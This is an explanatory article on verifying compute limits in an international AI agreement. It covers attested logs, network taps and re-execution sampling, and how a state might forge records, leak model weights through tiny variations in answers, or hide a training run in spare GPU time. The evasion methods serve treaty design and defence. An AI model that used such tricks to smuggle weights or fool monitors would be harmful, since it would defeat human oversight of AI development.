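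The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. Because GPU results vary slightly, the inspector has to tolerate small differences in a rerun, and an operator can hide information in them by choosing among answers that would all pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full speed, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The June job would leak at most 1.6 megabits a second, and at that rate the same model would take 58 days.

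Making the computation repeat exactly would close this leak. Cankaya and colleagues point out that inference can already repeat exactly when the hardware, software and batches are identical, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released GPU code designed for this purpose. The operator would have to log which requests the GPUs processed together, along with the software versions and random seeds. Alternatively, the warden could add just enough noise to the model's choice of words to mask the hardware differences.

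Faked breakdowns could carry a little more information. The operator can cut off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens at a chosen point and blame a hardware fault, and the choice of point conveys about 13 bits. At the failure rate that Meta reported for one of its training runs, 8,000 GPUs would have about four faults a day, which could carry roughly six letters of text. That is too little to steal a model, but enough for a secret model inside the facility to send out the answer to a short question.

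The gateway makes it hard to get a hidden job's results out over the monitored links, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the job. Cankaya suggests memory challenges as an optional extra check. The inspector fills a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and demands random pieces of that data within a deadline. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours, so the operator would lose some computing time.

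The method also depends on the monitored links being the only way data can leave. A technician could carry out a disk, and researchers have sent data out of isolated computers by radio, through power lines and by heat. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, everyone who enters, and radio and sound from the servers. The inspector would install the sensors, which could send only an alarm. Relying less on the chips therefore requires more guards, cameras and searches.

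### What exists in 2026

Many of the gateway's parts are already in use. Germany's stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and American researchers built an active warden from a programmable network switch in 2020. The complete gateway is still a design, which Cankaya and colleagues say needs testing in practice. They tested a simulation written in Python that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much.

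Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared types of network tap and run a first test of memory wiping. It is also studying whether passive splitters work on the fastest links inside a data center. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built an active warden into the circuits of a programmable chip, though this would probably suit a treaty better than a reprogrammed switch. It is also unclear how one side could safely raise an alarm when the two processors disagree. For a first demonstration, Cankaya and colleagues propose one AI server, one gateway and one server to check the results, and expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

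## Could a state that controls the facility forge a consistent record?

A consistent forgery is a false account of what a data center ran that passes every check in force. The operator of the June facility needs one for the month to hide a forbidden training run. How hard it is to produce depends on the checks. If the inspector only verifies signatures, the operator only has to name the job "chat-serving-prod". If the inspector also has hashes of the network traffic, the operator also needs a month of plausible chat.

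A forger may have to pass checks that do not exist yet. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to re-examine stored records with newer software, so a forger would have to guess what a program written years later might check. Withholding the records would not help the state, because an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation already works roughly like this.

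### Rewriting June in August

Suppose the operator honestly logs "pretraining-run-7" in June and an administrator changes the logged name in August. A log alone can't prevent this, but witnesses can, unless at least three of the seven are dishonest. Even then, any log head the inspector kept from June would contradict the new log.

The new story also has to fit everything that happened after June. If a July job loaded the model that the June job saved, the operator has to change both entries, along with the backups and the internal GPU bills. Each month of delay adds more entries that refer to the old ones, so a state that plans ahead would probably record false entries from the start.

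### A false name from the first minute

An operator that logs a training run as "chat-serving-prod" at midnight on 1 June doesn't need to alter the record later. The log preserves the false name, and seven honest witnesses sign it. Attestation can reveal this only if the approved software can't train a model, or if it records the setting that makes it do so.

The operator must still pass re-execution and compute accounting checks. For every hour it falsifies, it needs prompts with answers that the declared model would really produce, but it has already used that hour's computing power for training. It might prepare the answers earlier on other machines. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest making a job's output depend on a value that the inspector supplies while the job is running, so that answers prepared earlier won't match.

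If the operator disguises the forbidden run as a permitted training run, the records have to look like training. Baker and colleagues list several signs to check. For example, the weights shouldn't jump abruptly between saved versions, and a model should show memorization of its most recent training data. However, a legitimate but unusual training method might not show these signs. The inspector can also compare the job's power use with the pattern expected for such work. But an operator might be able to run the declared job in fewer GPU-hours while imitating its usual power pattern, and nobody seems to have established how hard that is.

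Physically limiting the connections between groups of chips would make the false name less useful. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text answers but not the data that chips exchange in training. The operator could still lie about what each group did, but it couldn't efficiently combine 8,000 GPUs into one training run.

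### Genuine quotes from other machines

The inspector's list of recorded keys exposes a quote relayed from another machine, as long as the seals on the servers are intact.

Without that list of keys, the operator has to keep substitute machines responding to attestation requests for months. Each needs a clock that advances normally, a restart count that fits the maintenance records, and new measurements whenever the declared software changes. This is manageable for TPMs on a bench, but substitutes for 8,000 GPUs would cost $240 million. If they sat idle in June, electricity meters could reveal it. If they did the declared work, the June record would be true, and the operator would be hiding a second cluster elsewhere.

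Combining attestation with cameras and access controls, as Aarne proposes, would give the forger more evidence to keep consistent. Someone who swaps a server has to enter the room, so the door records, the video and the stated reason for the visit would all have to agree.

### A stolen signing key

An operator who extracts the key from a server's processor can sign any report for that server, and the inspector's list of keys no longer helps. The attested logger then offers no more assurance than a text file written by an administrator. Guards and seals help only if they prevent the extraction or leave signs of it. Witnesses still establish the time of each forged report, and measurements from the inspector's own equipment remain useful.

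At one request per server per minute, the operator would have to forge 43.2 million reports for the June job. Software could produce them, but each must match the job log, the restart counts and the genuine GPU reports from the same minute. If an update replaces the signing keys, technicians may also have to go back to all 1,000 servers. Once the witnesses have signed a log head that covers a forged report, the operator can't withdraw it, so if someone notices an impossible restart count in September, the signed June report is evidence against the operator.

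### Help from the chip maker

Guarding the servers doesn't help if the chip maker certifies false keys or supplies chips that produce false reports. Inspectors would have to rely on witnesses, their own equipment, and chips from makers that the state controlling the facility can't direct.

Re-execution is also harder in this case, because the inspector may want to repeat a job on the same type of GPU and would have to get that GPU from the same maker. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware. The inspector could also imitate the suspect GPU in software, but an expert they interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as long as the original computation, or almost three hours for one second of work. It would therefore suit only very small samples.

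The number of people the maker would have to involve depends on the method. Another expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail, so many employees would know. Issuing a false certificate might require only a few people with access to the signing key. The maker would also have to repeat or maintain the deception with each new firmware version and chip generation.

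### Where a forgery could survive

Each column in the table includes the safeguards of the columns to its left and adds another. The administrator has every password but can't open servers or extract keys. "Guarded hardware" means both sides control access to the servers.

| Operator's power | Log alone | Witnesses | Attestation | Guarded hardware | Inspector-owned taps with re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
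| Administrator | Survives | Survives if false from the start | Could survive if the approved software can also train | Could survive for the same reason | Could survive if small, or if re-execution misses the trick |
| Owner with physical access | Survives | Survives if false from the start | Survives with extracted keys | Could survive if the owner extracted keys before the guards arrived | Could survive if small, or if re-execution misses the trick |
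| Owner with the chip maker's help | Survives | Survives if false from the start | Survives with false certificates or dishonest chips | Survives | Could survive if small, if re-execution misses the trick, or if the inspector relies on the maker's chips |

Adding witnesses only stops a state from rewriting the record later, and a state with the chip maker's help can defeat both attestation and guards. The method in the last column is the most promising against a state, but it depends on a gateway that has only been designed and simulated.

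### Hiding a fifth of the month

In a hypothetical case, the facility's 10,000 GPUs run for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours. The operator declares all of them as permitted work but diverts 20 percent, or 1.44 million, to a forbidden training run and invents records for those hours. If each GPU can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the training uses 40 percent of that capacity, the run performs about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Five such months would exceed 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

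The inspector chooses 20 GPU-hours at random and has them re-executed. Each has an 80 percent chance of being honest. If re-execution always exposes a false hour, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. This looks excellent for so little work, but it depends on assumptions that the operator can attack:

| Change to the case | Chance that 20 samples expose the operator |
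|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The operator diverts only 2 percent | 33% |
| The inspector samples by job, and 5 of 1,000 jobs contain all the false hours | 10% |
| Re-execution recognises only one false hour in ten | 33% |
| There is an even chance that the operator has a trick that always works | 49% |
| The false hours are in jobs that the inspector may not sample | 0% |
| The declared work is genuine but took less time than declared | 0% |

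Diverting 2 percent yields only 144,000 GPU-hours a month. But Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training can be spread over several data centers with little loss of efficiency. Ten facilities like this one, each diverting 2 percent, could then match a single facility diverting 20 percent. If the inspector took 20 samples at each, the chance of catching at least one facility would return to about 98 percent. Baker and colleagues also warn that small violations of different kinds can add up to a large one, and suggest halving the thresholds for each kind to compensate.

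An inspector can also use the formula to calculate how much cheating could remain after a clean result. According to Cankaya's tables, 100 samples without a mismatch give 95 percent confidence that less than 2.95 percent of the records are false. In this facility, false records could still cover up to about 212,000 GPU-hours. After 3,000 clean samples, the limit falls to 0.1 percent, or 7,200 GPU-hours.

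If re-execution detects only one false hour in ten, the inspector can compensate by taking about 230 samples instead of 20. But if there is a 50 percent chance that the operator has a trick that always evades detection, no number of samples can raise the chance of detection above 50 percent.

Exemptions are a simpler way to evade detection. If the agreement exempts military work and lets the operator assign 20 percent of the GPU-hours to it, the diverted hours fit exactly within that allowance. The operator can also evade detection if the inspector can rerun jobs on only one type of GPU and the training runs on another.

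The case in the last row of the table is harder to detect, because re-execution checks a job's answers, not how long the original job took. Suppose the operator's serving software reaches 50 percent of the GPUs' peak speed, but the operator reports 40. The operator can then finish all the declared work in 80 percent of the declared time and train a model in the rest. Every declared answer is real, so even a million re-executed samples would match the record. A GPU maker that understated its chips' speed by a fifth would leave the same gap.

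To narrow the gap, the inspector can measure the GPUs' speed against known chips and, as in compute accounting, assume efficient software. Even then, according to Baker and colleagues, the operator could exploit differences between servers. For example, one server might be able to do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in a given time, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator reports 100 units of each job, as if each server had done the job it is slower at. In fact, each did the job it is faster at, producing 200 units of each, so half of the work was secret. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to assign jobs to the servers that suit them best. Taps between groups of GPUs could also reveal a large training run in the spare time.

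### Rehearsal and independent checks

A state can rehearse on a copy of the inspection system. It also doesn't have to simulate everything an honest data center would have done, because its forged records only need to agree wherever the inspector compares them.

Cankaya thinks practice helps the attacker but that the attack remains hard. The attacker has to get past every layer at once, on every attempt. They have to make the inspector's monitors produce plausible hashes and must later supply data that matches them, because the missing hashes would be noticed if the monitors were switched off.

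A state's chance of sustaining a forgery depends heavily on how reliable the forgery can become through rehearsal. If it had to pass four independent checks a day for 180 days, it would face 720 checks. With a 99 percent chance of passing each check, its chance of passing them all would be about 0.07 percent. With a 99.99 percent chance per check, that would rise to 93 percent.

With practice, the state could plausibly achieve the higher figure against public software that checks signatures, because it can run the same program at home. It is harder to copy the inspector's own processors, the guards' habits, or a test that the inspector keeps secret. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some verification methods so that outsiders can test them, and keeping others confidential. The operator may object to secret tests on its data, so these would need strict limits on what they can reveal.

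The checks also have to be independent. An electricity meter and a camera may fail together if the same corrupt guard looks after both, and so may reports from two chip makers under one government. Harack and colleagues conclude that every verification tool is imperfect and that inspectors often need combinations in which the tools cover each other's weaknesses. It seems feasible for a state to forge one convincing day of records. It seems much harder to hide a large diversion for six months while keeping the records consistent with the inspector's own taps, meters and re-execution. This assumes that someone has built those taps and that the operator hasn't found a trick that always passes the checks.

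### Cheating or a fault?

In the diverted-hours example, every mismatch was a sign of cheating. But suppose 1 percent of honest hours also fail to match because of hardware faults or mistakes in the records. An honest operator would then have an 18 percent chance of at least one mismatch in 20 samples. If the inspector initially put the chance of cheating at 10 percent, finding one or more mismatches should raise it only to about 38 percent.

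Several mismatches are much stronger evidence than one. An honest operator would have three or more in about 0.1 percent of cases, while an operator that diverted a fifth of the hours would have them in about 82 percent. These figures assume that faults are independent, but one software bug can spoil hundreds of records at once. If the threshold were fixed at three, the operator could also work out how much it could divert without much risk.

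The inspector could first repeat the re-execution, since a random fault in the test equipment should not recur. If the mismatch remains, the inspector can check the neighbouring hours on the same server. A flipped bit would probably affect one result, while a training run would leave a long series of false results. A bug might also affect a long series, but the operator should be able to reproduce it on a test machine with the same software.

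If the cause is still unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest steps of increasing severity:

1. The inspector asks for clarification.
2. Inspectors investigate the specific job or server.
3. They apply a more intrusive method to that part of the facility, such as reading code that would normally stay private.
4. They demand a temporary pause of the cluster.
5. The other parties impose partial penalties.

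An honest operator would lose 1.68 million GPU-hours if 10,000 GPUs were paused for a week, more than the operator in the example diverted in a month. The inspector's side could also use false alarms to slow a rival down, so the agreement should limit how often that side can demand a pause without finding anything.

Wrongly accusing a state of forgery could be worse than missing a real one. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. But if inspectors excuse every mismatch as a fault, an operator could let its honest records become unreliable for a few months before it starts to cheat. An agreed limit on the fault rate would make this less attractive, particularly if exceeding it automatically led to more samples.

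Even clear evidence of cheating may not show who ordered it. A company could deceive its own government as well as the inspector. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice. A government that reports the company first has some evidence that it wasn't involved. If it stays silent about a violation it should have noticed, it becomes a suspect too.

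### What insiders can add

A state would need people to forge a record, and they may talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models, and these lists probably omit many others, such as data center technicians. Some people may know something useful without realising that it matters. An engineer might remember only that the June job saved new weights every hour, which a serving job has no reason to do.

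Inspectors could show employees the relevant declarations in private and ask whether they match what the employees saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator regularly send staff to an office that the inspector secures. If all visits last the same amount of time, the operator can't tell who reported something. The questions would have to stay within agreed limits to protect trade secrets. An agreement could also offer whistleblowers money or asylum. The SEC, the American financial regulator, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

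Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a state can restrict the secret to a few carefully chosen people and watch them. AI may also take over more of the work, so that fewer people know about it. If each accomplice independently had a 1 percent chance of talking in a year, the chance of a leak that year would be 18 percent with 20 accomplices and 87 percent with 200. These figures are only a rough guide, because loyalty and fear affect whole groups at once.

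Technical safeguards increase the number of accomplices a state needs to forge a record. A few people can give a job a false name, but extracting keys from 1,000 servers takes teams of technicians, and altering a chip involves the maker's staff as well. Baker and colleagues therefore expect the technical and human methods to strengthen each other.

A tip from an insider would probably not convince a neutral state on its own, since the informant might be mistaken or paid to lie. But inspectors could still use it to decide where to look. If the informant names the job that contains the diverted hours, inspectors can take all 20 samples from that job instead of spreading them over 7.2 million GPU-hours.
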